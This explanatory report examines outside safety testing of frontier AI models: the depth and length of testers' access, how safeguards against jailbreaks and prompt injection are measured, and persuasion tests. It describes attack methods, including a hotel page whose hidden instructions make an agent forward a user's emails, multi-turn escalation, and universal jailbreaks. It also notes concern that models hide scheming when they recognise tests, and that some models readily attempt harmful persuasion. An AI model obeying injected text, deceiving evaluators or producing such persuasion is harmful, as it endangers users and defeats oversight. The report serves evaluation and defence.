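The main argument for giving testers deeper access is that tests can miss dangerous abilities a model has, which are called false negatives. This is likely when testers can only send prompts, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and the result depends on how well they ask. Rare behaviour is particularly hard to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who samples 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. She would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance, and a popular product might produce that many answers in minutes.

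A tester with access to word probabilities can estimate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. This works less well if the model could phrase the dangerous answer in many different ways. Training the model further can also bring out abilities that prompts alone don't reach.

A false positive is the opposite error, in which testers conclude that a model is more dangerous than it is. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and resources reduce these errors too, because testers can repeat a surprising result and find its cause. Developers have an interest in avoiding false positives, which could delay a product or make it refuse requests needlessly. But deeper access can also create false positives. If testers retrain a model to bring out an ability, and ordinary customers can't retrain it, the testers may be measuring a danger that only someone who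 had stolen the model could exploit.

The case is stronger for false negatives, because in research on openly available models, methods that work on a model's internals have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. For false positives, Charnock and colleagues offer a plausible argument but no experiments. They say that no outside evaluator has yet tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, so the benefits of AL3 for a model like Astra are still a prediction.

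The levels are partly an attempt to interpret the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but leaves open what that means. The Code accepts best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, and Charnock and colleagues match one level to each. As they read it, even AL1 includes access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to its chain of thought. This reading is partly inference, because the Code's explicit rule on such versions concerns monitoring after release. They argue that the rule should also apply before release because the costs and security risks are similar. Where the risk and the method call for it, evaluators must also get the system prompt, training data and earlier test results.

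Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly meet AL2. Companies have at various times let outsiders train models further on their own data or see word probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses. The requirement of 20 business days may well be harder to meet, even at AL1.

### How long testers get

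miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published testing times. The post is largely the work of Claude Opus 4.6, with human spot checks and corrections, and it tells readers to consult the originals if they need verified figures. It does quote the relevant system cards and METR reports, and SecureBio's own account confirms the dates for GPT-5.5. All but the last row of this table come from that list.

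| Model and release | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began seven days before release |
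| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days (2 to 9 April) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days (6 calendar days) |

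The units are inconsistent, so the two figures for o3 may describe the same period (three weeks contain 15 working days). The window before release can also differ from the time spent testing, as CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 shows. Developers often don't disclose the time, so the list may not be typical. Campaigns with individually recruited testers can run much longer. The GPT-4o campaign, for instance, seems to have had about ten weeks before the product's launch and continued after it.

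The EU Code says that at least 20 business days is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Charnock and colleagues call this a requirement in one place and use the softer wording in another. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says the same amount of time is often necessary for substantially new systems. The news site Semafor reports that the American government asks for 30 days before release (about 21 business days). An earlier plan would have required a 90-day review, according to TNW, another news site.

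None of the tests in the table clearly lasted 20 business days. METR's work on GPT-5 came closest. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but it delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and public information doesn't show whether its access continued after that. UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the Code's 20 business days.

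That doesn't prove that anyone broke the Code, because "most" allows exceptions and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about what the Code requires. But it creates a problem for their scheme. They assign AL1 to "best practice", which in the Code means practice that developers generally accept, yet the documented testing times fall well short of AL1.

With three weeks or less, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, build the software an agent needs to show its full ability, or repeat failed runs. These limits matter more as models take on longer tasks. When OpenAI's own experts tested whether Astra could break into a web browser, the model first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version without some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.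 Testers with four days of access could go through that sequence about twice. They could fit in more attempts by running several at once, but then they couldn't learn from one before starting the next.

### SecureBio and GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with Astra instead of the five it had agreed on with OpenAI, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The group also reduced the scope of its assessment. NPR doesn't specify what SecureBio dropped, or whether it did so because five days was already too short or because it lost one of them.

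OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work in the Astra system card lists what SecureBio did but doesn't mention the lost day or the reduced scope. SecureBio's earlier work on GPT-5.6 Sol included a Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and a task that involved writing code for a laboratory robot. Neither appears in the Astra summary, so SecureBio may have cut them. The evidence for this is weak, because OpenAI could have left them out for brevity, and the summary includes a test that SecureBio's post on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention.

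SecureBio still tested an ordinary pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only one and two configurations with safeguards. It measured the model's biological knowledge, gave it tasks to carry out as an agent, checked its refusals and had people examine its answers. SecureBio could probably do this much in four days because it runs many of the same tests on one model after another.

A short testing window makes it more likely that testers won't have time to follow up on what they find. On the DNA screening task, Astra's helpful-only version gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both scoring criteria. SecureBio's experts doubted how efficient and reliable the method was, and they left open whether it would work in practice. Testers need extra time for questions like this, though another two weeks might not have settled this one.

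Readers know about the lost day because SecureBio's policy is to disclose how long it had access and which versions it used, and to say so if it considers its access insufficient. OpenAI's summary does not mention that the test was shorter than planned.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, by contrast, provided no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, according to the passage of Anthropic's system card that miclchen quotes. Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

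Apollo tests models for scheming, and old tests work poorly for this if a model recognises them. Apollo had already said that evaluation awareness might explain the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Apollo had the same concern about Opus 4.6, the results of rerunning its existing tests would have been hard to interpret.

Apollo's involvement therefore isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 passed or failed. Declining was reasonable if the missing experiments could have reversed the conclusion. SecureBio's decision to run fewer tests was also reasonable, because a virology test score is still informative when the tester has skipped a different test. Anyone commissioning a test should agree with the tester beforehand whether they will decline or run fewer tests if time runs short, and should publish the outcome either way.

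### Why access is short and shallow

Developers say little in public about their reasons. Anthropic acknowledged that the testing of Sonnet 4.5 came at "fairly short notice" and needed a "very rapid turnaround", but did not explain why. In the white paper, OpenAI's staff mention legal and intellectual property concerns, and note that findings from an early version can be useless once the developer has improved the model or added safeguards.

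Charnock and colleagues suggest further reasons. Testers with deep access could leak secrets, use a helpful-only model for an attack, or work out the size and design of a model from its word probabilities. An evaluator who works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to. The developer's staff also have to supervise the work, and a long test can delay a release.

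Security is a better reason to limit how deep testers' access goes than how long it lasts. Once a company has trusted SecureBio with a helpful-only model for four days, another 16 business days probably adds little risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risk by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts, recording what they do and having them sign confidentiality agreements. A single liaison would reduce the burden on staff.

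The developer sets the release schedule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside testing and specify how extensive it must be. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. He expects this to get worse.

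Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. With access to word probabilities, for example, testers can get a steadier estimate from fewer samples. Extra documents are less useful in a short test because testers have little time to read them.

A developer can give testers an early checkpoint while the model is still in development, so that they can build and debug their tests, and then the launch candidate for the final runs. This addresses the problem of outdated versions better than a short test at the end. OpenAI did something similar with o3, giving outside assessors both early checkpoints and final candidates. The second stage still has to be long enough for testers to investigate anything that has changed, and the developer has to be willing to delay the release if they find something serious.

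## Testing safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a safeguard campaign, testers try to get the model to give help that the developer has forbidden. They want to know whether a determined person can get it, how much effort that takes, and whether a method that works on one request also works on others.

Reusable jailbreaks matter most when an attacker needs a lot of help. OpenAI worries less about a single harmful reply getting past one layer of defence, because it expects someone building a biological weapon to need tailored advice many times. This expectation is a hypothesis, and it fits weapons better than fraud, where one convincing letter may be enough.

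### How to measure a safeguard

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. Organisers have to decide beforehand what counts as a success. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red teaming, judges success. Graders rate the request before they read the reply, so that a dangerous reply doesn't make an innocent request look malicious. They then ask what the user would still have to do to cause harm. A user who gets only an explanation would still have to write the code and find a target, but one who gets working code would only have to find a target.

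An attack that rarely works can still be likely to succeed if the attacker can repeat it many times. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. After 300 attempts, it is about 95%.

Real attempts are not independent, though. A model might always answer one of 100 forbidden questions and never answer the other 99, so an attacker who asks one at random also succeeds 1% of the time. Asking that same question 100 times still gives only a 1% chance of an answer, but asking each of the 100 questions once is certain to produce one. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which improves their chances, and they may lose their accounts, which ends the attack.

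Testers should report the average success rate of attacks and how much the chance of success grows with repeated attempts. In one of its tests, OpenAI gives a model credit only if it withstands every attack within a fixed budget.

The time experts need to find a first successful attack is often easier to interpret, since a reader can ask whether a criminal would spend as long. UK AISI, which has tested safeguards for both OpenAI and Anthropic, compared two models released six months apart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a broad jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than seven hours on the second. But the figure depends on how good the experts are and what they can see of the system. It also applies only to the first attacker, since the next may need only a few minutes if the first posts his method online.

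Breadth is the share of forbidden requests on which one method works. A method that works on most of them, without a redesign for each, is called a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI (2026), in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, requires it to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. The nonprofit ran 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques against each of four models and calculated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the search found none after more than $14,200. The $14,200 figure is a lower bound for this method only. FAR.AI describes its attacks as basic, and someone with a better method might spend less.

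A jailbreak can also make a model less capable, so that it agrees to every request but carries them out badly. For Astra, testers therefore measured how wide a range of prohibited requests the model would comply with after a jailbreak, and then how much of its ability remained.

### What outside testers have found

The Microsoft AI Red Team spent several weeks testing GPT-5. According to OpenAI's system card, more than 70 Microsoft specialists tested the model by hand, and an automated tool extended the work to over a million conversations in 18 areas of harm. The team found the model highly resistant to generic single-message attacks. Tailored attacks over several messages occasionally worked, but they took a lot of effort and mostly produced moderate harm. OpenAI's summary gives no success rate or hours for these attacks, so nobody can use it to check whether a later model is harder to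 break. Microsoft also sells products built on OpenAI's models, which makes it a less independent tester than UK AISI.

In February 2025, Anthropic held a public contest in which anyone could try to get past the filters around one of its Claude models and obtain answers to eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest showed that the filters could be beaten, even though these successes were close to zero as a share of conversations.

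The Astra card has the most detailed recent figures. The table separates OpenAI's own tests from outsiders' tests, although OpenAI published all the figures.

| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts on high-risk biology, model without filters | OpenAI | Resisted 5.8% | Resisted 97.3% |
| Jailbreak prompts on cybersecurity, model without filters | OpenAI | Resisted 59.0% | Resisted 91.5% |
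| Automated prompt injection | OpenAI | Resisted 96.23% | Resisted 99.79% |
| Prompt injection, up to 15 attempts per scenario | Gray Swan | 27.0% broken | 8.5% broken |
| Harmful biology requests, with safeguards | SecureBio | Refused 66.2% | Refused 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests, with safeguards | SecureBio | Allowed 99% | Allowed 95.3% |
| Search for serious jailbreaks | Four private firms | No figure | None met OpenAI's criteria |

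The first row exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built those prompts with attackers instructed to break its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes Astra's score more credible, but the comparison with Sol still favors Astra.

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted fewer than 6% of OpenAI's high-risk biology prompts, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. These results are compatible because the two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI ran its test with the filters that protect its products switched off. Either result alone could lead a reader to greatly underestimate or overestimate Sol's resistance to attack.

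The four private firms' result of "none found" is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't disclose how many hours they spent, and they may not have searched for very long. OpenAI's own red teamers often had deeper access than these firms, including to the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. The company's searches found new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits, which OpenAI then took steps to block. One part of the automated work in those searches used about 200,000 GPU-hours.

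### Why prompt injection became a separate category

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotels, and one of the hotel pages might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's emails. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent this, because forwarding an email is an ordinary request. The model has to distinguish the user's instructions from those on the web page.

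Prompt injection was a smaller problem for chatbots, since a hijacked chatbot could mostly only give a bad answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that could browse, run code and read a user's files in connected services. OpenAI thought injections could do more damage than in its earlier products because the agent had so many tools at once. Several cybersecurity organisations attacked the agent before release, concentrating on ways to steal data. OpenAI reasonably withheld their attacks to avoid helping criminals, but it also didn't publish the attacks' success rate.

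In OpenAI's own tests, the agent ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of cases based on scenarios from red teaming, but it resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive data. An earlier OpenAI agent resisted 75%. These figures cover the model alone, while the product also had filters and asked users to confirm certain actions.

Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its arena, a public competition in which people try to hijack agents. The 8.5% in the table is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged across the harmful actions tested. That is much lower than Sol's 27.0%, but an attacker who plants text on a popular page can reach thousands of agents without extra work, so even a low success rate can produce many victims.

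Gray Swan now also publishes a tracker that compares companies' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two weakest models have openly available weights, so a business that runs one itself must supply its own protection. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 tests, but its model still came last on this measure, so the results show no obvious sign of favouritism.

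### Why one prompt is not enough

Scale AI's main test has 1,849 single prompts about cyber misuse. Oathout and colleagues report that the worst of six models, an openly available one, gave harmful replies to 44% of them, and the best two to under 1%. A buyer might reasonably take that as a sign that the best two are safe.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) argues that people usually get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard recounts the company's example of a romance scam, in which the user claims to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals an interest in vulnerable people with money.

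Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user and react to each answer. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. The second model behaves more like a real attacker than a fixed script does, but each run goes differently, so testers need several runs to get a stable result.

*Proprietary problems* (2026), from the networking and security company Cisco, reports that three models failed more often when attacks ran over several messages instead of one. The failure rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for one model, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro.

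These results don't prove that gradual escalation causes the higher success rate, because a longer conversation also gives the attacker more chances. Ten independent attempts at 2.74% each would succeed about 24% of the time, which is almost exactly the figure for GPT-5.4. To separate the two explanations, testers could compare long conversations with sets of independent attempts that give the attacker the same number of chances. The distinction matters to developers because a model that loses track of a conversation needs a different repair from one that is unreliable.

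Anthropic's second complaint is about refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail to help people who need it. In biology and cybersecurity, "an appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal", the company writes in a passage quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Anthropic wants models to help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold the operational details.

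Agents create a further problem for refusal rates, because an attack can fail by luck. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents under attack over several messages, examined 100 cases in which the agent had done nothing forbidden. An AI judge found an explicit refusal in only 58. In the other 42, the agent might have been confused, failed to carry out the action, or handed the customer to a human. The researchers chose the cases to cover a range of models and settings, so 42% is not a general rate. But an agent that was merely confused by an attack might well comply next time, perhaps after an upgrade makes it more competent.

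Two human annotators agreed with that judge 95% of the time on average, which is encouraging for a yes-or-no question about refusal. Whether a reply is harmful is harder to judge. Anthropic cautions that an AI judge may rate a dangerous answer as safe because it comes with a warning, and recommends checking such judges against human experts.

### When refusing is the failure

Developers can make almost any safeguard look strong by making it refuse more. Before its public contest, Anthropic ran a private one in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype of its filters without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic had to relax it. OpenAI acknowledges that some of GPT-6 Luna's good jailbreak scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse. Luna is a smaller relative of Astra.

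SecureBio's results for Astra show a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Astra refused many more harmful biology requests than Sol did, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI also found a slight increase in unnecessary refusals in its own biology test, although it claims that Astra improved on both measures across its wider safety tests. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm the extra refusals prevented. A count of refusals doesn't measure this because, as SecureBio has pointed out, replies to harmful requests vary a lot in how risky they are.

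In cybersecurity, the burden of safeguards falls mainly on defenders, who need to know how an attack works to stop it. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real. With the looser settings that OpenAI gives to approved defenders, it completed 92%. This arrangement is sensible if approval is quick and fair, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project and never applies will still be limited by the standard safeguards.

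Oathout and colleagues argue that refusing a developer who asks how a port scanner works "protects no one", since an attacker can use a more permissive model. This argument is convincing for port scanners, which textbooks explain, but weaker for a new exploit that only the best models can write, because the attacker may have no alternative.

To measure both errors, testers need matching harmless requests, as in the brief on voting notices. Scale AI's *Fortress* (2025) pairs each of more than 1,000 expert-written attacks with a harmless counterpart and scores every model separately for risk and over-refusal. Testers also have to read the answers the model gives, because a model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) counts evasion as an unwarranted refusal and uses human ratings of the helpfulness and correctness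 of replies to 200 prompts.

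## Testing for propaganda and persuasion

Propaganda is persuasive material, often false or misleading, that someone spreads for a political purpose. It is harder to test for than most misuse because the harm depends on more than the text. A false story about an election, for example, does no harm until people read and believe it. Organisers therefore have to test four separate things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

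| Question | How to test it | Who judges | What a result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model write propaganda when asked? | Many requests, some of them disguised | Human graders or an AI judge | How willing the model is |
| Does its writing persuade people? | An experiment in which people give an opinion before and after talking to the model | The participants, through their own ratings | The average change of opinion in that setting |
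| Can it run a campaign at scale? | An agent gets a goal and a set of accounts on a simulated network | Investigators who know real influence operations | Skill at organising, but not real reach |
| Does it slant its own political answers? | Matching questions from opposing sides | Raters with different politics | Whether the model treats the sides alike |

### Will the model write it?

Early testers mostly examined whether models could write effective propaganda. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 reported that the model could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, though invented facts made it less useful where accuracy mattered. Experts judged the writing but did not measure its effect on readers.

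Ahmad and colleagues report that open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in the safeguards against images that lend themselves to misinformation. A language model rewrites each user's request before it reaches the image generator. For some of the gaps, OpenAI built an automated test of whether that language model refused a bad request or changed it enough to make it acceptable. The test is easy to repeat, but it doesn't measure whether a picture that gets through would fool anyone.

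FAR.AI's method, described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model tries to persuade a user in conversation. It covers 600 topics, from harmless opinions to terrorist recruitment. Testers instruct the model to persuade a user of a statement, and a second model plays a user who disagrees. A third model then judges whether the tested model's latest message tries to persuade. Failed attempts count too, because a message that fails with one person may work on another. Simulating the user also avoids the ethical problem of trying to persuade real people to join a terrorist group.

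*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported results for three released models. On indisputably harmful topics, such as mass murder and human trafficking, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it almost every time, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the two better models refused only 15% to 20% of the time when the topic was a conspiracy theory or undermining human control of AI. A political propagandist is more likely to want a conspiracy theory than an argument for mass murder, so these two models have improved less on the topics that may matter most for elections.

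Gemini's result also depended on the instructions and the reasoning setting. The instructions described the exercise as a research study and told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, the rate was 75%. When the researchers changed how much the model reasoned before answering, the rate was about 90% at the low setting and 25% at the high one. A buyer who sees only one of these figures could easily misjudge the model.

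*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that FAR.AI told Google about its 2025 findings and that Google quickly began work on a fix for future models. But Gemini 3 Pro then did worse, and rates rose and fell between intermediate Gemini releases, so testers should repeat this test on every new version.

In a five-week student project, Begmuratov (2026) ran part of the test on four models with openly available weights. The models attempted persuasion on 85% to 100% of conspiracy statements, and the safety training of small models worked less well in Uzbek. The study is small, but it gives organisers another reason to test in the language of the people a propagandist would target.

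Unlike FAR.AI, which worked independently on released models, Google's outside testers worked before release, and their result was much more reassuring. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the testers sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. The report does not name the testers or give the rate.

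Both results may be right. FAR.AI explicitly told the model to persuade someone, while Google's testers may have used many prompts that were easier to refuse. "Overtly harmful" is a narrower criterion than "attempts to persuade". The outside testers also had an earlier version of the model. Google DeepMind argues that the final version's capabilities were not materially different, but a model can become more likely to write propaganda without becoming more capable.

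### Does the writing persuade anyone?

The cheapest persuasion tests involve only AI models. In MakeMeSay, a game from OpenAI, one model tries to get another to say a codeword within 15 turns. The first model may not use the codeword, and it loses if the other model guesses it. MakeMeSay is the only manipulation test in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). xAI ran the test itself and describes outside testing only of refusals, deception and scheming. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games against a version of the smaller Grok 3 Mini, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, because it did badly on such a simple test.

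MakeMeSay is a weak basis for that conclusion, since getting a chatbot to say a word has little in common with changing a voter's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Grok 4.20, and found that AI was better than champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing people's opinions. The result pools several models, so it does not prove that Grok alone would outperform the human experts, but it is a good reason not to rely on MakeMeSay.

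The choice of simulated listener can also affect the score. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Shanghai AI Laboratory tested how well models persuade other models and found newer reasoning models considerably more capable than earlier generations. The researchers also trained models to resist persuasion, which reduced the shifts in opinion by up to 62%. People haven't had that training, so a model that scores low against a resistant listener might still persuade voters.

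Hackenburg and colleagues studied 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 real people between October 2025 and May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute funded the research and employs some of the authors. The study used commercial models, and no developer commissioned it as a pre-release test.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with that group, AI moved opinions by about 13 points and the debaters by 8.3. The table gives AI's lead over each group of human persuaders.

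| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | AI's lead in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowdworkers | None; £12 an hour | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice; £24 an hour and bonuses | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues; about 8 paid hours of research | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
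| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours studying the AI that beat them | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice; £140 an hour | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the two effects is much more certain.

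AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Results from long conversations therefore don't transfer directly to short social media replies, so organisers should test the format they are worried about.

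False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing them. Their sense that the other side had lied had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false. A developer therefore can't rely on readers to notice false claims that its safeguards miss.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after most of the opinion conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new donation decision. The participants were paid volunteers, and they stayed in a political conversation for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would do with a stranger online.

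### One topic, two scores

A refusal test and a persuasion experiment can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a developer worries that a foreign group will use its model to convince voters that postal votes go uncounted. Its brief to the red team covers two candidate models, A and B, and sets the test in an invented country so that participants don't leave with false beliefs about their own elections. The figures below are also invented.

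For the refusal test, organisers write 200 requests for messages making the false claim. Some are blunt, and others are presented as research or campaign work. Each model gets every request five times, for 1,000 attempts per model. An AI judge records whether each reply tries to persuade, and two people check a sample. Model A complies 50 times (5%) and model B 900 times (90%).

In the persuasion experiment, 900 adults read the same short description of the country's voting system and rate their trust in it from 0 to 100. Organisers randomly assign 300 people each to talk to a helpful-only version of A, a helpful-only version of B or a neutral chatbot. Participants rate their trust again, then learn that the claim was false. Compared with the neutral group, trust falls by 9 points with A and by 3 points with B.

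If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on each comparison is about 3.2 points. A's effect is therefore clear, while B's could be zero. A looks more dangerous than B in the experiment, the opposite of the refusal test result.

The right response depends on how persistent the attacker is. Someone who makes one request and gives up will get more from model B on average, because 90% of 3 points is 2.7 and 5% of 9 points is 0.45. A patient group will keep looking for a prompt that works on A, then use it in every later conversation. The developer should train B to refuse and, with A, focus mostly on preventing jailbreaks. A single combined score would not show that the two models need different fixes.

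OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its own framework, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last updated in April 2026, still includes harmful manipulation among its misuse categories. Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind found that the model used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. But a study with 610 people found no statistically significant difference in how much the two models changed beliefs or behaviour.

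Kowal and colleagues object that the study was too small. Its margins of error were very wide, and on one measure the odds that a participant would switch sides had more than doubled. They think Gemini 3 Pro was probably more persuasive as well as more willing. The estimates point that way, but the study was too small to either establish or rule out a large increase, so its finding of "no significant difference" offers little reassurance.

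*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a version with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to a version with the same kind of goal but no such instructions, or read a set of one-sided cards. On public policy, the first version used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%, but their effects on people did not differ significantly. Both versions were more effective than the cards on most measures.

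Results also differed by subject and country. On health, the version without manipulation instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing beliefs. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test on British volunteers may therefore poorly predict a model's effect on voters in an Indian election.

### Does reach matter more than the text?

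Sceptics argue that distribution limits propaganda far more than writing does, because persuasive text is already easy to produce but hard to get in front of an attentive audience. Hackenburg and colleagues take this argument seriously, pointing out that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does and that platforms can block automated accounts by verifying users' identities.

The effect of a persuasion operation depends on how many people it reaches. If an operation got 1% of voters into conversations as effective as those in the experiments, a rough calculation puts the shift in average opinion across the electorate at about 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, falling to about 0.02 points ten months later. A well-targeted operation might still affect a very close election, but most operations would probably change very little.

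The reply is that conversational AI makes persuasion easier to distribute, because a program can hold thousands of conversations at once and answer each person's objections, while a canvasser talks to one person at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public, and evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. In research so far, labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

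This evidence is stronger on whether AI can be used for propaganda than on whether the propaganda works. Reports that an operation used AI don't establish that it changed anyone's mind. The evidence on personal targeting is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles worked much better and another in which personalisation made little difference. The persuasive advantage of conversation may come mainly from answering questions and supplying facts, which doesn't require a detailed profile of each voter.

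Organisers could test whether a model can run a campaign by giving an agent a political goal, a budget and fake accounts on a closed network with working fraud detection. They could measure how many accounts survive, how often a person has to step in, and how much each sustained conversation costs. Anthropic's test of a simulated influence operation with a helpful-only model addresses part of this question. Organisers would also need a human team with ordinary software for comparison, because spammers managed large networks of accounts long before language models.

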